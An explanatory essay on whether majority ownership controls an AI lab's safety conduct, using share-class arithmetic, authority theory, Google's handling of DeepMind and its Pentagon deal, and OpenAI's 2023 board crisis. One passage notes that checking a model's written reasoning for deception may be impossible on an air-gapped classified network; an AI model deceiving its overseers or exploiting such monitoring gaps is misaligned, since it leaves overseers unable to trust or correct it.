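# Whether majority ownership gives real control over an AI lab's safety conduct

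## What owning a company does and does not let an owner decide

An AI lab's safety conduct is how it tests, monitors and secures its models, when it delays, releases or withholds them, and which uses it permits. Owning most of a company usually brings the power to choose who runs it, and so, seemingly, to decide its safety conduct. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, legal control has not always settled who runs the company, nor has the power to appoint the board required majority ownership. In November 2023 the nonprofit that had full legal control of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days agreed to take him back. The same nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's entire board, although it held only 26 percent of the stock when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

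So a body with all the formal power lost a dispute over one appointment, while another picks every director with only about a quarter of the value. This is puzzling mostly because people tend to assume that "ownership" includes the power to make a particular decision happen, as well as a share of the profits and a share of the votes, when different people can hold each of the three.

### Shares, boards and officers

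A company is a legal person. It holds its own property, signs its own contracts and employs its own staff, while investors own shares in it. An ordinary share combines a vote with a claim on part of the company's value and profits. Shareholders elect the directors and approve fundamental changes, such as a merger or a new charter (the company's founding document). *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) points out that their right to decide hardly goes further.

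The board of directors decides the rest. It appoints the officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers, and they direct the staff. A controlling owner is anyone who can choose most of the directors, whatever the size of their economic stake. Such an owner normally acts through other people. It can replace directors who approved a release it dislikes, but merely holding shares does not entitle it to order an engineer to stop the release.

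When one company owns a controlling stake in another, the owner is called the parent and the other company its subsidiary. A parent may own all of a subsidiary or only part. A division, by contrast, is a department of the parent and has no board of its own. In a joint venture, two or more firms own a company together under an agreement that divides the rights to run it, so a firm with 60 percent of the shares may still need its partner's consent to change the budget or replace the chief executive.

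OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a less common corporate form. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes Anthropic's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". PBC status changes what directors may consider, but it doesn't give the public a vote in choosing them.

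### How a tenth of the value can carry most of the votes

Shares can carry different numbers of votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares with equal claims on its profits. A founder keeps ten and outside investors hold 90, with one vote per outside share. If each of the founder's shares carries ten votes, the founder has 100 of 190 votes, or about 53 percent, with only a tenth of the company's value. If each carries 13.5 votes, the founder has 135 of 225, or 60 percent.

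If one holder owns a fraction *s* of a company's shares, each carrying *k* votes, and every other share carries one vote, that holder has *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes. This is a majority whenever *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten-vote shares the threshold is one eleventh, so a founder can sell 90 percent of the company and still outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a real case close to the invented one. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has 61 percent of the votes but roughly 13 percent of the economic stake, according to a shareholder proposal in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* from PRI, a network of institutional investors. Another proposal, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asks the board to move to one vote per share within about seven years. Given Zuckerberg's share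 of the votes, that proposal cannot win a majority unless he votes for it.

It used to be unusual for a US company to go public with more than one class of stock. About 10 percent did so over the four and a half decades before 2025, compared with 41 percent in 2025, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

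A special share goes further and separates a particular power almost completely from the economic stake. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial interest, elects most of the directors through a class of stock with no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation similarly controls OpenAI's board through a special share that it holds in addition to its ordinary stock. The Foundation could therefore sell its whole economic stake and still control the board, as Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the ordinary equity at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, with another $26.8 billion in rights to future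 shares.

Elon Musk has both devices at SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired the AI lab xAI in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), his shares carry ten votes each, and that class of shares elects a majority of the board by itself. CII (2026), an association of large investors, objected in a letter to SpaceX that the class would keep its right to elect 51 percent of the directors as long as a single share of it remained. If only one share remained, its holder would choose most of the board while owning a negligible part of SpaceX's value and having very few votes on anything else.

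### Who holds what in December 2026

The table lists the economic stake, the votes and the choice of directors separately for five labs. The percentages for Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, come from the final prospectus, as reported in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Musk's economic stake in SpaceX is an inference. investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026) reports that he held 12.3 percent of the one-vote shares and 93.6 percent of the ten-vote shares, which would give him 85.1 percent of the votes only if he owned about half of all the shares in the two classes combined. JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports from the amended prospectus that he was to keep more than 82 percent of the votes after the public sale.

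| Lab | Economic stake | Votes | Choice of directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26%, staff and other investors 47% (October 2025) | No single holder has most of the ordinary stock; the Foundation alone has special voting rights | The Foundation appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models |
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%; the public, staff, founders and other investors hold the rest | The seven co-founders jointly have 50.1% of the general vote; Amazon and Google have no general vote | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; the general vote elects three |
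| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent, owns all of it; investment institutions hold much of Alphabet | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have just over half of Alphabet's votes between them | Page and Brin, if they vote together, for Alphabet's board; Alphabet's management for the lab |
| xAI | Musk had about half of SpaceX's voting stock before the public sale | Musk, more than 82% at SpaceX | Musk, for SpaceX's board |
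| Meta | Zuckerberg about 13%; other investors hold the rest | Zuckerberg, 61% | Zuckerberg, for Meta's board; the AI lab is a division |

Majority ownership, meaning more than half of the value, is rare among these companies. Alphabet clearly has it over DeepMind, and Musk came close to it at SpaceX. Everywhere else, the person or body that chooses the directors has a minority of the value or, like Anthropic's trust, none. Anthropic's two largest outside investors have no say in the general vote. Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI, slightly more than the Foundation does, but cannot appoint any directors. The label "Class N" may confuse readers of the filings because it refers to the powerful special share at OpenAI and to the stock without general votes at Anthropic.

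### Who takes the safety decisions

Board members do not usually make decisions about a model directly. Labs differ and publish little about who approves what, but they usually divide the work roughly as follows. Evaluation teams design and run the tests for dangerous abilities, sometimes with outside testers, so they largely decide what counts as a warning sign. Security staff protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) within a budget that the officers set. Engineers and policy staff monitor how customers use the model. Policy and legal staff draft the rules on permitted uses, and sensitive contracts, such as those with a military, go to the chief executive.

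The decision to release a model is the one that most often reaches top executives. Research and product managers propose a date, the safety teams report what they found, and the chief executive or a small group of officers decides whether to go ahead, delay or withhold. Directors typically approve the general safety policy and hear about major releases in summary. At OpenAI, unusually, the Foundation also has approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a model's release, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *November update* describes. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, a group of its directors, oversees this work. Even there, the committee has no grounds to halt a release until someone on the staff runs the right test and passes the result up.

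### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their theory, someone with formal authority can lack real authority when others are better informed.

A superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects whose results neither knows at the start. Each can spend effort finding out. The subordinate then recommends a project, and the superior, who has formal authority, can always overrule the recommendation. If she has learned the results, she picks the project she prefers. If she hasn't, overruling means choosing without that knowledge and risking a much worse project, so she does better to approve the recommendation as long as their interests overlap to some degree. The central result is that a superior who knows less than the subordinate tends to approve whatever the subordinate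 recommends, which gives the subordinate the real authority.

Managers can decide most proposals even when the board could lawfully overrule every one. In a hypothetical example, a board informs itself about one proposal in five, while the managers inform themselves about nine in ten. The board's own judgement settles 20 percent of the proposals. In 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), only the managers are informed, so their choice goes through. In the remaining 8 percent, neither group knows enough and nothing happens.

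Aghion and Tirole identify conditions that shift real authority from superiors to subordinates. Overloaded superiors investigate less. Urgency has the same effect, as in their example of a company director who gets involved only when the annual report arrives and usually has to accept it. Splitting the right to intervene among several superiors who must all agree weakens it further. An owner also has a reason to hold back deliberately, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. Where the two sides want very different things, a subordinate may do better by keeping the superior ignorant, which is worrying for anyone who relies on managers to report danger.

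In the theory, an uninformed superior still has one good option. If some of the possible projects would do her real harm, she can refuse to approve any project until the subordinate shows evidence that rules those out. A board could treat a model release this way. This works only with "hard information", meaning evidence the superior can verify herself. A manager's assurance that the tests went well would not count, and much of the evidence about an AI model's safety may be closer to such assurances than to proof.

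The basic model is also limited because it assumes that the subordinate carries out whatever the superior finally chooses. Quitting matters only in a variant where her choice would leave him much worse off. OpenAI in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave, looks more like that variant. The theory doesn't cover whether the superior's own aims are good. It assumes she wants the project that benefits her most.

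### From a vote to a changed decision

Put company law and this theory together, and an owner's votes change a lab's safety conduct only if the answers to several questions come out right:

1. May the owner lawfully require the act, or only elect directors who might?
2. Does it learn of the danger in time to do anything about it?
3. Can others outweigh it? Employees can leave, and suppliers of money or computing power can withhold them. Rival holders of votes matter too: Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule its trust.
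4. Do the people below carry out its orders, in substance as well as on paper?
5. Does it want safety in the first place?

The last question differs from the first four because an owner who passes those four has real control, but can use it to release a dangerous model sooner.

People disagree about who really decides largely because they disagree about which of these questions is the biggest obstacle. Some think owners decide, because whoever chooses the board can eventually replace anyone who resists. Others think staff and managers decide, because they know the models and an owner who drives them out is left with little worth owning. People who design trusts and foundations for AI labs rely on special voting rights, because they expect a lab to behave differently if someone with no profit at stake chooses its directors. Still others think only government decides, because every private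 owner is in the same race and only a state can bind all the competitors at once.

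## The view that owners decide: Google and DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, an AI lab in London, in 2014 and has owned all of it ever since. The founders sold on conditions that would keep their most powerful technology out of Google's sole control, and they spent most of the next seven years trying, without success, to turn those conditions into a legal structure. This is probably the best example for the view that owners decide a lab's safety conduct, because the founders were famous and hard to replace and had asked for protection before they sold, yet Google still kept control.

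### Why an owner might win in the end

A parent company can usually control a subsidiary without giving it orders, because it appoints the directors, sets the budget and can move people and projects to another part of the group. These powers can leave a promise of autonomy intact but with nothing to apply to. For example, a safety board with the right to review a subsidiary's research has little left to review once the parent moves that research elsewhere.

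A contract between a parent company and its subsidiary is also awkward to enforce. If the parent breaks it, the subsidiary has to sue, and the parent picks the directors who decide whether to sue, though those directors have legal duties of their own.

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), by the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy, makes the general point that people at the top of a firm delegate the right to decide and can always take it back. A subordinate is protected by the owner's interest in keeping its word. In a simplified version, breaking a promise gains the owner *B* once, and keeping it preserves goodwill worth *V* a year, mainly because good researchers join and stay. At an interest rate *r*, that goodwill is worth *V*/*r* today, so the owner keeps the promise as long as *B* is smaller than *V*/*r*. If the goodwill is worth £50 million a year and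 the interest rate is 10 percent, the owner keeps the promise as long as breaking it would gain less than £500 million.

Safety promises are especially vulnerable because *B* grows as AI becomes more valuable. The pressure on them is therefore greatest when the technology becomes powerful, which is when the founders most wanted them to hold. *V* can also grow if star researchers become scarcer, so the theory doesn't imply that autonomy must collapse. But the owner can keep reopening the question. A promise with a hypothetical 80 percent chance of surviving each year would have only a 13 percent chance of lasting nine years, the time between DeepMind's sale and its merger with another Google lab.

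### What DeepMind asked for and what it could enforce

Google and DeepMind have not published their agreements, so this history relies on press reports, often with unnamed sources, and on Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* (2026), for which DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gave interviews.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on an explicit promise never to use its AI for military or weapons purposes, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner's account of his 2026 resignation from the lab. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that the two sides also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave an ethics board control of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) if DeepMind ever built it. The founders' strongest right was to refuse to sell, and they gave it up in the sale. After that they relied on promises from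 their new owner. The one about general intelligence would take effect only if DeepMind built it, and nobody could say when that would happen. Even if the founders had signed in their own names and could sue, a court would have had to decide whether such an AI existed.

A safety board with outside members, including SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk, met at SpaceX's headquarters in 2015. Within months Musk helped to found OpenAI, a direct competitor, which gave Google a fairly good reason not to share information with such a board again. DeepMind had obtained outside review in principle, but apparently could not make Google call a second meeting.

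DeepMind's founders then proposed a nine-member governing board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (Google's parent since 2015) and three independents. Neither side could have won a contested vote without at least two of the independents. This would have been a serious transfer of power if Alphabet had also given up its ability to replace the directors or rewrite the charter. Otherwise, Alphabet could have undone the arrangement once it lost a vote. The founders never got the board, so they gained no rights they could enforce.

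The founders called the separate body they wanted a "global interest company", a term with no legal meaning. Insider reported in 2021 that they later pursued a company limited by guarantee, a British form without shareholders that charities often use. Alphabet would have kept funding the research and received an exclusive licence to the technology, subject to a ban on weapons and surveillance. Of all the proposals, this one came closest to solving the enforcement problem, because no shareholder would have remained to change the rules, but removing the existing shareholder required that shareholder's consent.

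The founders also planned to leave with money from other investors. Google couldn't cancel their right to quit, but it would have kept the code, the trained models and the computers. The new lab would also have needed an extremely rich backer. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 record a loss of £477 million, and a Google company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts.

At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told employees that a separation from Google was coming. They had no binding agreement, and Google kept revising the terms. Meanwhile, Google continued to use its ordinary powers as owner. In November 2018 it announced that it would take over DeepMind's health team, and the independent panel that DeepMind had set up to review the team's work ended.

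Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the negotiations were over, The Wall Street Journal reported the following month. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. DeepMind's chief operating officer was to join the council, which gave the lab a say, but it could easily be outvoted.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. DeepMind had no right to refuse. Hassabis became head of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. He had more staff and computing power than before, and he was now responsible for Gemini, the family of models behind Google's AI products.

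The timing of the merger fits the theory of lent authority well, because ChatGPT had suddenly made Google's divided research effort a competitive disadvantage. The end of the talks fits less well, since it came more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. Google seems to have been unwilling to give up ownership even when the commercial pressure was much lower.

### The Pentagon contract

Google later adopted its own rule against AI for weapons, similar to the founders' condition. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance violating international norms. Google removed those exclusions in February 2025, citing global competition in AI. The Next Web traces Google's return to military work through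 smaller steps, from a share of a $9 billion cloud contract in 2022 to AI agents for the Pentagon's unclassified systems in March 2026.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to develop prototype AI tools, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The Pentagon later pressed all four to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Google agreed. It signed at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026).

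The text of that deal is not public, but The Information reported its main terms. The Pentagon may use Google's AI on classified work for any lawful government purpose. Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google must also help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks. The deal states that the AI isn't meant for mass surveillance of Americans, or for weapons that pick their own targets without proper human control. But experts cited by Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, read this statement as unenforceable. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on surveillance, although OpenAI had published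 only part of it.

Turner spent two months trying to prevent this. His account is useful mostly because he went to nearly everyone at Google who might have had real authority. About 250 employees of DeepMind and Google's research arm signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported that the brief made some officials more wary of relying on Google.

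Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force and banned profiling people who weren't already under investigation. A review body of seven senior staff would have advised on contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business. Dean didn't take up the suggestion that he lead it. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they never did. Senior managers had kept assuring him that Google wouldn't sign, and a DeepMind researcher described similar assurances in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Turner learned of the signing through a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

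By the day Google signed the deal, more than 600 employees had sent its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, a letter opposing it. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that rejecting all classified work was the only way to be sure of preventing harmful uses, which could otherwise happen without their knowledge.

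Google defends the contract. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that providing access to commercial models on industry-standard terms is "a responsible approach to supporting national security", and gave logistics, translation and cybersecurity as examples of Google's government work. Google also says it remains committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. In a memo to staff reported by Nolan, it wrote that it "proudly" works with the US military. When more researchers resigned in October, Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

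That process sometimes stops projects. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. The withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg saw and Turner cites, though Google's official reason was a lack of resources. Google had entered the contest a few weeks earlier and had already advanced in it, so withdrawing was a real restraint. But the review was Google's own and gave DeepMind no rights.

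Andreas Kirsch, who thought Google's oversight inadequate for military AI, and Sofia Liguori, an engineer who worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori had stopped work the day after Google announced the deal. She told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she helped force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff, but the Pentagon contract stayed in place. A colleague still at the lab expected people at the start of their careers to replace those who left, which would let an owner change a lab's values by waiting for staff who object to leave.

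### Who overruled whom?

This history doesn't clearly show Google overruling DeepMind, because Hassabis himself co-wrote the February 2025 announcement that removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance. When an interviewer asked whether he had compromised, he said he didn't think so, pointed to a more dangerous world and argued that companies needed to work with governments. He may have agreed with Google because a decade inside the company changed his mind, which would support the view that owners decide, or he might have come to the same conclusion as the head of an independent company.

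"Owner" is ambiguous here too, because Alphabet owns DeepMind but Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of Alphabet's votes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who used to work at Google, said in a 2025 interview quoted by Turner that Brin disliked military uses of AI. If Brin still felt that way in 2026, he either didn't get what he wanted or didn't care enough to insist, even though he and Page could together replace Alphabet's board. The case is good evidence that a parent company's managers can prevail over a subsidiary, but much weaker evidence that the controlling shareholders directed those managers.

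The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also gave Google a strong reason to sign, regardless of what its owners or researchers thought. And Turner's inference that Dean never threatened to resign is shaky. He reasons that a threat would have won at least some binding terms, but a failed threat would look the same from outside.

### What DeepMind kept

DeepMind lost every argument about its structure but kept a good deal of influence. It continued to choose much of its own research, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It kept a team working on the safety of future AI. In 2024 it introduced the Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that sets levels of dangerous ability, for instance in cyberattacks, at which Google should add protections. Hassabis also had more standing inside Google after the merger than he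 had as head of a partly independent lab.

DeepMind could not enforce any of these against Google. The framework is a company policy that Google can amend, and the February 2025 version leaves approval of some safety plans to a mixture of DeepMind's councils and a Google-wide one. The lab may well still hold the real authority over testing, because its researchers design the tests and understand the results. It's hard to find a public case in which DeepMind's safety staff wanted to hold back a model and Google overruled them. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before it published a model card, the document that summarises a model's tests, but neither Google nor DeepMind has said publicly who chose that timing.

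The Pentagon contract makes it difficult to argue that Google controls only DeepMind's structure and customers and leaves safety to the lab. A lab's safety conduct includes which uses it permits, as well as the filters that Google must adjust on request. The contract may also affect monitoring. Turner argues that any credible case for Gemini's safety would rely on people checking the model's written reasoning for signs of deception, and that Google's staff can't do this on a classified network. He is guessing about the technical arrangement, but the guess is plausible. *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google announced in May 2025 that customers could run Gemini at secret and top-secret levels, and that it was authorised to supply the Pentagon with an "air-gapped" system, one with no connection to outside networks. If the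 Pentagon runs Gemini that way, Google's choice of customer also determined who can monitor the model.

The evidence that owners decide is strong for permitted uses, suggestive for monitoring, and thin for testing and release. Alphabet owns all of DeepMind, so the result may not hold for labs that are only partly owned. Google owns part of Anthropic, for example, but can't reorganise it.

### Hassabis's case for influence from inside

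Hassabis eventually stopped believing in the kind of protection he had spent years trying to negotiate. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he told Mallaby. He thought that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that people writing a safety charter years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He thought it was better to work on earning Google's trust, because someone Google trusted could help decide safety questions as they came up.

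This argument has some merit. The 2015 safety board did little good, and the condition about general intelligence shows how hard it is to write a useful rule for a technology that doesn't exist yet. Google's leaders also have to listen to the person who runs their main AI lab, whereas they could have treated an outside board as a nuisance. Hassabis's position is stronger than it was in 2014 because Google now depends far more on his lab's models.

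Turner thinks Hassabis has this backwards. He argues that a person at the table faces the same crisis a board would, but owns shares in the company, has friends among colleagues and has no duty to explain the outcome to anyone. He also points out that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after Google had turned down the alternative. Turner sees the Pentagon contract as the test, and the lab's leaders got no binding restrictions from it. Google may have dropped worse terms because Hassabis objected, but Turner considers the terms it signed close to the worst he could have imagined.

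The argument for inside influence may be more convincing for model releases, where a lab head who refuses to approve a launch can cause the parent company serious trouble. But this influence happens in private, so outsiders can't tell a leader who prevents bad decisions from one who has gradually come to agree with them.

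## The view that staff and managers decide: OpenAI up to November 2023

OpenAI's staff had a much better alternative to staying than DeepMind's founders, who had few good options outside Google. When the nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman's quick return is the best evidence for the view that staff and managers decide a lab's safety conduct.

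### Assets that can resign

Economists have often explained owners' power by their control of assets. No contract covers every situation, and a factory's owner decides what happens there when the contract doesn't. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, Rajan and Zingales (1998) argue that people also get power from access to a critical resource, which is the chance to work with a machine, idea or person the business depends on. An employee with access can learn skills that are valuable mainly in that business. If she learns them well, she becomes hard to replace and can bargain by threatening to leave, even though the shareholders' votes haven't changed.

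Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, give the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors disliked the agency's direction and tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The investors kept the same legal rights, but over a much smaller business.

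An AI lab owns valuable things, such as its code, cash and model weights. But much of the knowledge needed to train the next model is in its researchers' heads, and a court can't make them stay, though it can stop them from taking files. The weights also lose value quickly, because rivals keep releasing better models.

Suppose a lab is worth $80 billion with its staff and $20 billion without them. An owner who cares only about money should drop any order that would make everyone leave, unless the order is worth more than $60 billion to the owner. An owner who cares about safety should mainly consider what the staff would do next. If they would build the same models for somebody else, the owner would lose its say over the work without making anyone safer.

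The threat is more credible when capital is easy to raise. Rajan and Zingales point out that managers can then raise their own money, buy similar equipment and stop depending on the parent company's. In 2023 investors were eager to fund AI, but a frontier lab also needed enormous computing power, which few companies could provide.

### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computers and staff, so they set up a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. As general partner, the nonprofit had the authority to run the company. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on the profits but no vote on who ran the company.

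OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated that the cap on a $10 million investment would apply only after $1 billion in returns. If that investment would otherwise have earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

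A cap this high limited the first investors' earnings only if the company was extraordinarily successful. It did not affect an investor whose money grew twentyfold. Below the cap, the first investors had about the same reasons as any other investor to want the company to grow.

The rules on control gave stronger protection. The company's first duty was to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, even at the expense of its investors. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting this, and their paperwork opened with a warning in a large purple box. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

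A majority of the directors could also add or remove board members, which left the board "answerable only to itself", according to *Non-profit motives*, an article in The Economist. By 2023 employees and investors owned most of the operating company through a holding company, and Microsoft had a minority stake. The nonprofit still had "undisputed control", according to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026).

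Three directors left the board in 2023, and six remained. The co-founders on the board were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Any four of the six could remove a director without warning or a formal meeting.

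### Five days in November

Sutskever and the three independents used that power on Friday 17 November. Altman learned of his removal on a video call, five to ten minutes before it took effect. In the public announcement, OpenAI (2023) said the board removed him because it had found he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples and did not mention a dangerous model or a safety dispute. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive.

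The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed. On Saturday the board discussed bringing Altman back and reportedly agreed in principle to resign, but let the deadline pass.

By Sunday Murati, whom the board had chosen as chief executive about two days earlier, opposed the board and was planning to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. At least two other executives had reportedly turned down jobs from the board, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had declined to discuss merging the two labs.

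On Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of existing OpenAI shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale at risk. This gave staff who owned shares a strong reason to want him back, whatever they thought of the board's complaint. Leaving would also have cost them money, since shares in an empty company would be worth far less. Rajan and Zingales recommend equity that employees earn gradually as a way to hold a firm together. At OpenAI, equity seems to have tied the staff to the company's value and to Altman much more than to the nonprofit.

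The two sides announced a settlement late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a director. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation. In March 2024 the investigators concluded that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. Thrive's share purchase went ahead.

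In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen call what happened "a management coup". *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, credits Microsoft and "an irreplaceable labor force" with Altman's return, an explanation close to Rajan and Zingales's theory.

### What came out under oath

Much more became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. He had a competing lab, and OpenAI called the suit an attempt to slow down a rival.

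Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, although the dismissal had looked hasty in 2023. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and that in a 52-page document Sutskever accused Altman of setting executives against one another and of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner said the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to its oversight, and that there was "no one single cause".

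The witnesses also connected the complaint about candour to safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers thought a new model didn't need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account didn't match Altman's. Shivon Zilis, a former director and the mother of four of Musk's children, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 2022 without any communication with the board.

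McCauley said the nonprofit structure could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This is a serious problem for any kind of controlling owner, because directors who can't rely on the chief executive's account may not know which model to ask about.

Altman disagreed with all of this, telling the jury that he was honest, had not tried to deceive the board, and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". The witnesses against him included people who had lost a fight with him or had since started competing companies, so their accounts deserve some caution. But Murati's is hard to dismiss as a grudge, because she had wanted him back. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that she thought the company was "at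 catastrophic risk of falling apart" and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever gave a similar reason for changing sides, saying he signed the letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

Nadella testified that he had not known in advance about Altman's firing and couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors afterwards. He called their handling of it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown* reports that he denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. But he texted with Altman about new directors and acknowledged opposing the candidacy of Diane Greene, a former Google executive,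 because of her ties to Google, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*.

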